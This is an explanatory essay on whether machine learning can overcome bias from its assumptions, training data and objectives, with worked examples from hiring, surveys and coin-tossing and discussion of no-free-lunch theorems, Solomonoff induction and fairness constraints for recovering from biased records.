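# Whether machine learning can overcome the biases in its objectives and training data

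## What bias means in machine learning and where it enters

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks train such programs on old loan applications, and chatbot companies train theirs on much of the text on the internet. The resulting rule, called a model, makes mistakes, and some of them are systematic. A hiring model may underrate the same kind of applicant year after year, and an image classifier may recognize snowmobiles only in pictures with snow. Systematic mistakes like these are usually called "bias," but people also use the word for several of the possible causes and for at least one thing that is not a fault. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey, says the field has "abused" the word. In *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), Hellström, Dignum and Bensch counted nine statistical senses in which a finished model can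 be biased, in addition to the causes they listed.

### Learning as a search for the smallest loss

Take an invented company that wants software to rank its job applicants. It has records of 10,000 past applicants. For each one there is a list of features, written x (years of experience, a test score, whether the person's employment history has a gap), and a label, written y, which is 1 if a manager hired the person and 0 if not. Training looks through a set of candidate rules for the one whose outputs come closest to the labels on average:

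$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of examples, $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate rules, and f(xᵢ) is the score that a candidate f gives to applicant i. The loss function ℓ measures the error on each example, often as the squared difference between score and label. "Arg min" means the candidate with the smallest average loss.

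Suppose that, among applicants with the same experience and test scores, managers hired 60 of every 100 without an employment gap and 30 of every 100 with one. If the model gives everyone with a gap the score s, its average squared loss on them is 0.3(1 − s)² + 0.7s², which is smallest at s = 0.3. A rule that gave both groups 0.6 would have a loss of 0.30 on the applicants with gaps, compared with 0.21 for a rule that gave them 0.3. Training therefore favors the lower score over the even-handed one, because it fits the hiring records better.

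Somebody has to supply the formula's three parts: the candidates (and a way of searching them), the examples, and the loss. Bias can enter through any of them.

### Three places where bias enters

Inductive bias, which comes with the candidate set and the search, consists of the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it. A learning method needs some such basis because, as Hellström and colleagues point out, infinitely many functions fit any set of examples perfectly, and most of them merely memorise it. A rule that listed the company's 10,000 past applicants with their labels, and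 scored everyone else zero, would have zero loss on those examples but would be useless for assessing new applicants.

Restricting the candidates avoids this but limits what the model can learn. If the company allows only weighted sums of the features, every extra year of experience must add the same amount to the score, so the model cannot learn that experience stops mattering after the tenth year, however many flawless records it trains on. If the company instead allows nearly any function, the model may fit chance patterns in the sample.

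The training procedure itself favors some functions over others, through settings such as the size of each adjustment and the point at which training stops. Suppose every past applicant with a certain certificate had also applied through the company's website, and nobody else had. A rule that rewards the certificate and a rule that rewards applying through the website would then fit the records equally well, so the method's inductive bias would determine which one it learned. It has been proved that no learner can do without inductive bias, and the bias is a defect only when its assumptions are wrong for the problem.

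Data bias is a systematic difference between the training examples or their labels and the part of the world they are meant to represent. It has two forms, which need different remedies. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates them with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She collects many more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its training data had included too few of them. Her colleague has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but his model does not improve because the raters had underrated women, and the new examples carry the same kind of ratings.

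They explain that sampling and measurement are separate operations. Sampling determines which people are in the records, while measurement turns their real qualities into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data in the same way changes only the sampling. Enough data will average out random measurement errors, but not errors that fall more heavily on one group. In the invented company, a million records would establish the scores of 0.6 and 0.3 more firmly than 10,000 did. Scarcity is a milder problem because more examples do help. A group that makes up 5% of the population supplies few examples even in a perfectly representative sample.

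Objective bias is a systematic difference between what training rewards and what its designers, or the people it affects, want. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how easily it arises in hiring. An employer wants personable sales staff but has no way to measure "personable", so it uses sales figures instead, and "good employee" becomes "applicant with the highest predicted sales". Sales figures are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Even with accurate sales records and a rich candidate set, the model will still favour a pushy seller over one whom customers like. *FairTargetSim* (2024), which describes a simulator for trying out different definitions of a good employee, notes that the choice of definition can change how many people from a given group the company hires.

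The form of the loss matters as well as the target. Squared error penalizes underrating a strong applicant as much as overrating a weak one by the same amount, but the company may not consider those mistakes equally bad. The parties involved may also want different things. In Suresh and Guttag's example of predictive policing, the police may care most about missing nobody dangerous, while residents of the neighbourhood may care most about not being wrongly flagged. Researchers disagree about whether bias is fundamentally a problem of data alone, though every record in the salesperson example is correct.

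### One case, two descriptions

The line between data bias and objective bias depends on what the labels are meant to represent. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions. If the label is meant to represent merit, many applicants with employment gaps are labeled wrongly, and the data are biased. If it means "a manager hired this person", every label is correct, and the bias is in the objective, which rewards the model for predicting managers' decisions. Hellström and colleagues similarly argue that a model meant to forecast whether a bank will approve a loan application should reproduce the bank's prejudices, but a model meant to advise the bank should not.

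Neither description is the true one, but they suggest different repairs. Somebody who thinks the labels are wrong will try to find out how far managers marked people down, and undo it. Somebody who thinks the target is wrong will look for another measure, such as how well people did once hired. (That measure has its own gap, since nobody observes the performance of the applicants the company turned away.)

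In 2018 women headed 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly men did not misrepresent those companies. Google reportedly changed the results anyway to show more women. Correcting the data could not have settled whether to make that change, because the decision depended on what the pictures ought to show.

### The statistician's bias, and unfairness

Two older meanings of "bias" overlap with these three without matching any of them. In statistics, an estimate's bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. A bathroom scale is biased if it reads two kilograms heavy on average, but not if its readings average out to the true weight. *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) uses "statistical bias" in roughly this sense, for systematic differences between a population's true parameters and the estimates. Data bias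 commonly produces statistical bias, and inductive bias can too. Statisticians often accept some statistical bias on purpose because an estimate's expected squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance (how much it varies from sample to sample), and using a smaller candidate set usually reduces the variance.

In law and in the news, bias means unfair treatment of people, often by race or sex. Hiring software became notorious for it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most large American companies, must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

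Unfairness in this sense is a judgment about what a system does rather than how an error enters it, and the judgment depends on the standard of fairness used. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One standard is that a high-risk rating should mean the same thing for every group. COMPAS nearly met it. In the counts that Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) reproduce in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, 63% of the Black defendants rated high-risk reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants rated high-risk. Another standard is that defendants who do not reoffend should be equally likely to be rated high-risk, whatever their group. COMPAS failed this one, giving high-risk ratings to 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white ones (349 of 1,488). (Leavy and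 colleagues print 47% for the Black defendants, from a total that does not match their own table entries.) Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2017 that, outside special cases, no risk score can meet both standards.

The snowmobile classifier has biased data but treats nobody unfairly. Making a model fairer is also a different task from correcting its data. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that imposing a fairness rule on a model trained with biased data can make the unfairness worse.

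### How a language model is made

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages, each with different examples and rewards. The first stage is text prediction. Each x is a stretch of text, each y is the word or word fragment that came next, and the loss is large when the model gave y a low probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to behave in any particular way.

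A base model continues documents, so it does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. A version with further training gave his name and dates in office, then stopped. Developers usually begin this further training by training the model on written questions with good answers, using the same loss as in its original training. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others copied.

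Then comes preference tuning, which makes the model favour the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Judges compare answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to turn such judgements into a score for any answer. The language model then learns from the scores by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Lambert explains the method with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random; over many attempts it comes to repeat whatever earned points. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its policy. For a language model the situation is a question x, the action is a whole answer y, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

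$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Developers include the penalty because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a model optimized for it without restraint gets worse at doing what people wanted.

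In the newest stage, reinforcement learning continues without the reward model. The reward comes from a checker, a procedure that tests an answer without human judgement, for example by confirming that a sum is right or that a program passes its tests. This stage was small at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on the text prediction that came before it. Reinforcement learning's share of processor time has grown quickly since, and some 2026 training methods use this stage to train several specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them.

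All three biases can enter at each stage, and they can again be described in two ways. For example, if judges tend to prefer longer answers, their choices are either inaccurate labels of quality or accurate labels of a preference that nobody meant to reward.

### What it means to overcome a bias

A system has overcome a bias if its behaviour no longer depends on it. Suppose the invented company trained its system twice, once on the real records and once on records from managers who had ignored employment gaps. The system has overcome the managers' bias if both runs lead to the same ranking of new applicants, including kinds of applicant on whom nobody has tested it. The same test applies to objective bias, comparing training on the proxy with training on what people wanted, and to inductive bias, comparing learners that started with different assumptions.

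Meeting this standard is much harder than making a bias disappear from a test. If the company deleted the column that records employment gaps, the model could still infer most gaps from age and years of experience. If the company tested the model against past decisions held back from training, the scores of 0.6 and 0.3 could appear correct. Passi and Barocas observe that when training and test labels share the same error, no one can tell from those labels when the model is wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company in this position, whose hiring model appears to pass a fairness test because the test relies on the same performance reviews that the model learned to predict.

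A bias can change direction without going away. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 paired job postings through each of 14 language models and found that racial bias in résumé screening had reversed between model generations, so an applicant's race still affected the outcome. They link the reversal to changes in the training that follows text prediction.

The question is which biases a learning system can overcome using the examples and rewards it already has, and what people must add to overcome the rest. They might add knowledge of how the managers marked people down, or fair assessments of a few hundred applicants.

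## Why every learner needs assumptions, and when data overrides them

Mitchell argued in 1980 that no learner can do without inductive bias. A learner without it would accept every rule that fits the examples and classify a new case by majority vote among those rules. If job applicants differ in only three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of applicant. If the company has records of six kinds, four rules fit those records perfectly, because each of the two remaining kinds could be a "hire" or a "reject". For either kind, two of the four rules give "hire" and two give "reject", so the vote is tied. Adding features does not break the tie, because every rule that gives "hire" for a new kind of applicant has a counterpart that differs only in giving "reject" for that kind. The learner can therefore classify only the kinds of applicant already in its records.

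People seldom notice this because their own assumptions already favor one answer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0, with 19¹⁵ functions giving each answer. One of them calculates x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and keeps only the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9.

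The cubic looks contrived, but it belongs to a small family of functions, x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A statistician might object that families flexible enough to include the cubic will fit almost anything by luck, but this one has 361 members, the same number as the family of straight lines ax + b. Learning theory favors small families but doesn't determine which one to pick.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, turn Mitchell's tie into a result about error rates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain it with breakfast. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method has to fix a guess for each of seven situations (no data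 yet, after T, after N, after TT, and so on), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Here are two of them, the second of which guesses "tasty" on the first day:

| History | Errors of "always tasty" | Errors of "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Each method makes 12 errors in 24 guesses. It makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two in each of three others, and three in the last. The other 126 methods have the same record. Whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the histories that remain possible, so any guess is right in half of them.

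Practitioners often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples, testing each method on them, and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that, counted over all possible target functions, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses. He had put this more bluntly in earlier papers, writing that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this view, nobody can justify preferring cross-validation without assuming something about which functions the world is likely to contain.

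### The dispute over the average

Critics object to the words "on average". Giving every possible history equal weight is a strong assumption about the world, even if it sounds like no assumption at all. George Boole recognized in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, the balls already drawn are no guide to the next one. Similarly, someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of coin tosses must still put the chance of heads on the next toss at one half after seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis that describes such a world as one "in which learning is impossible", so we should expect all methods to do equally badly there.

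Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the real world. He points out that dropping it does not by itself favour anyone's method, because as many other weightings favour one method as favour its rival. He therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever uses a method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting weightings equally repeats the disputed step of weighting worlds equally, and that Wolpert has given no reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all. Their argument is stronger, because the claim that all methods are equivalent needs a premise about how to weight worlds, which the theorem does not supply.

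Their reply does not show that learning can work without assumptions, nor do they intend it to. They still accept a weaker result that involves no averaging, which is that every method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves several versions of this result for learners that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. In some versions, every method has a rival that succeeds in a completely separate set of situations. In others, every method has a rival that succeeds everywhere the method does and in other situations too, so no method is best.

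Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods need a model as well as data. The model states the user's assumptions. For example, the company from the first section might specify weighted sums of an applicant's features, and the method would then look for the best one. Learning theory can prove that, under suitable conditions, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the examples comes close to the best rule in the model. No such proof exists for picking the rule with the most errors. Cross-validation has a similar advantage over its opposite.

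These proofs justify a method given a model, but the model still needs a separate defense. This is still progress, because somebody can investigate whether each year of experience adds the same amount, but not whether nature is uniform. That investigation will also rest on assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this may start an endless regress.

A system can learn most of its assumptions from experience, but it needs some others to start from. Gordon and desJardins described the choice of a bias as a search that a learning system can carry out itself. Experience with earlier problems might guide the search, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch result applies again, with each past problem treated as a single example and the next problem as the unseen case. They illustrate this with an evolving population of imaginary creatures, each of which computes one fixed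 function of the kind described above and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection produces good guessers only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

### When data override the starting assumptions

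A learner that must start with assumptions may still lose them. Take two people who disagree about a coin. Each has a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible rates of heads, and each updates it by Bayes' rule: after every toss, multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the result, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, b), which behaves as if its owner had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n tosses, the estimated chance of heads is

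$$\frac{a+h}{a+b+n}$$

The first person starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior and expects 10% heads, while the second starts with Beta(9, 1) and expects 90%. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, their estimates are 601/1,010 (about 0.595) and 609/1,010 (about 0.603). The gap between them after n tosses is 8/(n + 10), however the coin lands. It shrinks from 0.8 at the start to 0.4 after ten tosses, 0.07 after a hundred and less than 0.01 after a thousand. A stronger prior takes more data to override. Someone who started with Beta(100, 900) would also have expected 10% heads, but would estimate only 0.35 after the same 1,000 tosses.

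David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, applies it, a learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities, with probability 1, if the learner gives some positive probability to everything that could really happen with positive probability. Two learners who both meet this condition therefore converge on each other. The simplest way to meet it is to have a list of hypotheses that includes the truth and to give every item on the list a positive weight. (A coin's rate of heads can be any number between 0 and 1, so no single rate has positive weight under a Beta prior. For predicting the next toss, it is enough that the prior gives positive weight to every interval around the true rate.)

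There is also a limit on what a bad prior can cost. Score each prediction by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner gave to what happened, so that a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. Write w for the starting weight of some hypothesis, μ(x) for the probability it gives to a whole sequence x, and ξ(x) for the learner's own probability for x. Since ξ(x) is a weighted sum that includes the term wμ(x), it is at least that large, and so

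$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)}+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a learner who believed the hypothesis from the start. A learner who gave the true hypothesis a weight of one in a thousand therefore loses at most ten extra bits in total, however much data it sees. With a weight of one in a million the limit is twenty bits, and with a weight of zero there is no limit.

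Ruling out the truth is much worse than doubting it, because more data can't correct the mistake. Suppose a third person is certain that the coin does not favour heads, and spreads their prior evenly over rates from 0 to 0.5. After the same 1,000 tosses their estimate is about 0.498, and further tosses will push it closer to 0.5 but never past it. The company that allows only weighted sums has the same problem if experience stops mattering after ten years.

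The learner must also update correctly. If a coin lands heads 600 times and tails 400 times, a learner who discards every third head as a recording error will count 400 of each and grow increasingly sure that the coin is fair. The data must also bear on the question. If a clerk reports some tails as heads, everyone will converge on the clerk's rate of reporting heads, and the data may not be enough to determine the coin's actual rate.

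These conditions also explain the no-free-lunch result. A prior that puts equal weight on every sequence of tosses amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, although it sounds open-minded. It rules out a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so a learner who starts with it can't learn from the tosses. The Beta(1, 1) prior, which puts equal weight on every rate of heads, also sounds open-minded, but it does allow learning and gives an estimate of 0.600 after the same data.

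### Solomonoff induction

A learner can avoid the danger of a zero weight by giving every hypothesis a positive weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in 1964. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. By the inequality above, a pattern that takes a 500-bit program to describe adds at most about 500 bits to the learner's loss. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this makes general learning possible if we assume only that the world has some structure, without specifying what kind. They find the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems absurd, because nobody who has seen only black ravens all their life thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. Wolpert replies that a preference for short programs is another prior,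 and so is consistent with his theorems.

The choice of programming language shows why Wolpert is right. In a language with a built-in command for the cubic above, the cubic is simpler than the straight line. Solomonoff's defenders answer that any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length to a program. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, using the wrong language adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss. That is negligible over an endless stream of data, but with three examples it could determine the prediction. Sterkenburg notes that, for any particular sequence, two choices of language can give probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

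Solomonoff induction also cannot be run on a computer, and every version that can be run misses some learnable pattern. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by checking the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a digit to which it gave no more than one half. The sequence follows a computable rule, so some other program predicts it perfectly, but the first predictor never gives the next digit a probability above one half. Sterkenburg adds that any runnable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of language, so "approximate Solomonoff" has little content as advice.

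Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a bias is unavoidable and propose measuring length with programs that can look things up in anything the learner already has access to. Writing out *Hamlet* takes many bits, but a computer connected to the internet can fetch it with one short command. They prove that a rival can beat the resulting predictor, beyond a small constant, only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. This is a good answer to the question of which language to use, but it only compares the predictor with other methods, and they say they cannot be sure it will be accurate. Its assumptions now depend on what the learner happened to have access to.

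### What neural networks assume

Image classifiers and chatbots run on neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large enough network can represent almost any function, so its structure rules out very little. Its inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions more easily than others.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured a neural network's bias towards simple functions before training. As Sterkenburg recounts, they repeatedly set the network's parameters at random and recorded which function of yes-or-no inputs it computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones, and the frequencies roughly followed Solomonoff's halving rule when complexity was measured with a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg warns against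 treating this bias as the universal prior. It favours one kind of simplicity, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

Designers can change this bias. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), it depends on a network's architecture and training procedure, and even on the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input. The paper's experiments search for activation functions that produce better biases. The best strength for the bias may depend on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work in which a stronger preference for simplicity improved results on image tasks, but distinguishes the role of this preference in different types of task.

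A simple pattern can be the wrong one. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traces research on "shortcut learning", the tendency of networks to learn surface regularities instead of the intended task. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, a language model from Google, relied partly on shared words to predict whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. Later work linked such failures to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simpler rule when a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training data.

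More data can sometimes fix this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections for its errors. For the classifier that recognizes snowmobiles by the snow, suppose the snow rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong on 5% of the training pictures, while a rule based on the machine's shape takes 2,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the snow rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per training picture, so the snow rule gives the shorter total description up to about 7,000 pictures, and the shape rule does after that. But if every snowmobile in the training set stands on snow, the snow rule has no errors to correct and gives the shorter description however many pictures there are.

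More data can also do harm. Suppose the shape rule makes a few errors after all, and a much longer rule avoids them by using faint marks left by the cameras that took the pictures. With enough pictures, the shape rule's errors outweigh the longer rule's extra length, so the classifier adopts the longer rule and then fails on pictures from other cameras. Marty and colleagues identify both situations in theory, and found that real networks, tested on partly synthetic data, switched between features in the predicted order.

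Making a network larger does not seem to remove its preference for simplicity, and may strengthen it. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger networks add a simplicity bias that helps prevent overfitting, but require considerable computing power and memory. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which non-linear networks, especially deeper ones, relied more on shortcuts. This evidence is limited and predates the largest models of 2026.

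Scale has had a clearer effect on the assumptions that designers build in by hand. Image classifiers once relied on hand-designed features. Convolutional networks replaced these with a more general assumption, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with even weaker built-in structure have since largely displaced convolutional networks.

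## Data bias: what must be known to correct it

Suppose the invented company treats "a manager hired this person" as a label for "qualified", and its managers hired 30 of every 100 applicants with an employment gap. Perhaps 30% of these applicants were qualified and the managers judged them all correctly. Or perhaps 60% were qualified and the managers turned away half of them. If a share q of the applicants is qualified, and the managers miss a fraction ν of the qualified, the share with a positive label is

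$$q(1-\nu)$$

This equals 0.3 when q = 0.3 and ν = 0, when q = 0.6 and ν = 0.5, and for many pairs in between, such as q = 0.4 and ν = 0.25. More records would make the estimate of the hiring rate more precise, but they would fit all of these pairs equally well. The true rate is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine it without a further assumption.

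More detailed records do not help either. If the managers miss half of the qualified people among these applicants at every level of experience and every test score, the model's scores for all of these applicants will be half what they should be, and nothing in the records will look odd.

### How a large sample goes wrong

Missing people cause the same trouble as wrong labels. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

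$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

The left side is the average in a sample of n people minus the average in the whole population of N. On the right, σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ to around 1/√N, which is tiny for a large country. Without random sampling, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The error is then about ρ√N times the typical error of a random sample of the same size, so the same small correlation causes a larger error in a larger population.

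Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) retells it with 2.3 million respondents, about 1% of eligible voters, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points between the response rates of Trump's supporters and everyone else. If half of all voters support Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answer the survey compared with 1.05% of the others, the survey puts his support at 47.5%, 2.5 points too low. The usual formula gives a margin of error below 0.07 points. Although the correlation ρ is only about −0.005, a random sample of 400 people would be about as accurate. Meng concluded that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" after finding a correlation of this size in a real 2016 election survey, whose errors were worse, relative to its stated margins, in states with more voters.

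The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns allowed an unusually good test of survey accuracy, because governments counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues compared three American surveys with the official count. In May 2021 a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. At its worst, this survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people a week, which followed standard methods for recruiting a representative sample, came much closer.

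Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 24 of 34 German surveys significantly overestimated vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, and that the median error was 9.8 points. But seven of the eight earliest surveys had underestimated the rate, so a correction learned from them would have made most of the later estimates worse.

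Meng's formula explains these errors but cannot correct them by itself, because calculating ρ requires the population average that the survey was meant to find. The vaccine researchers had official records to compare with, but the company has no comparable count of qualified applicants.

### Recovering the right rule from biased records

Training can sometimes undo a bias that nobody has measured. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for a population with two groups. Group A's records are accurate. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and its records are biased against its members. The best possible rule may use different criteria for the two groups, but it accepts the same share p of each. It also makes random errors on the same share η of each, because the features do not fully determine who is qualified.

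Bias can enter group B's records in two ways. Under-representation bias removes people from the data, keeping each qualified member with probability β₊ and each unqualified member with probability β₋. Labelling bias then marks each remaining qualified member as unqualified with probability ν.

The proposed remedy is to look for the rule with the fewest errors on the biased records, but only among rules that satisfy a fairness constraint called equal opportunity. Such a rule accepts the same share of positively labelled people in both groups:

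$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{positive},A)=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{positive},B)$$

Blum and Stangl's theorem says that, with unlimited data, this search finds the best rule for the true population if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

The first condition holds when the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased records than a rule that rejects everybody, and the second when it makes fewer than a rule that accepts everybody. No other comparisons are needed, because Blum and Stangl show that any rule that meets the constraint can be turned into one that is only too strict or only too lenient, by the same amount in both groups, without adding errors. The number of errors then changes linearly as the rule gets stricter or more lenient, so it is always smallest at one end of the range, which is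 either the best rule or the rule that rejects or accepts everybody.

Suppose group B has 600 applicants, and the best rule accepts 300 of them and is wrong about a third of the people on each side of its cut-off. Then 200 of the 300 people above the cut-off are qualified, as are 100 of the 300 below it. If the records of two thirds of the qualified applicants go missing, the remaining data contain about 67 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants above the cut-off, and about 33 qualified and 200 unqualified below it. Unqualified applicants now outnumber qualified ones on both sides, so ordinary training rejects the whole group.

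The constraint prevents this because the missing applicants came evenly from both sides of the cut-off. The best rule accepts 67 of the 100 positives left in group B and two thirds of the positives in group A, so it still satisfies the constraint. A rule that rejects all of group B accepts none of its positives, so it would have to reject all of group A too. Compared with the best rule, rejecting everyone avoids 33 errors on group B's records but adds one error for every six members of group A, so it makes more errors overall when group A has more than 200 applicants. The constraint therefore restores the right rule as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population.

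The guarantee is stronger when group B is smaller. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the method works for any amount of either bias, as long as some of the group's qualified members remain in the data with the correct label.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives a simpler explanation of why the method works. The bias lowers the apparent chance that a member of group B is qualified, but does not change the ranking within the group. In the example, a true chance of two thirds appears in the records as 40%, and a true chance of one third appears as 14%. Ordinary training rejects anyone below 50%. The constraint forces it to use a lower cut-off for group B, which works because the ranking is still correct.

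The method can fail if the bias affects some of the group's qualified members more than others. For example, if managers marked down long employment gaps more than short ones, the records could rank a strong applicant with a long gap below a weaker one with a short gap. Moving the cut-off would not change that order. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the bias affects all of the group's qualified members equally.

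### Other constraints, and reweighting

The right constraint depends on the type of bias. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires the two groups to have equal acceptance rates among people with negative labels. It works as well as equal opportunity when qualified people are missing from the records, but fails when managers have mislabelled them as unqualified. This is because the best rule correctly accepts the mislabelled people, who count in the biased records as unqualified people wrongly accepted.

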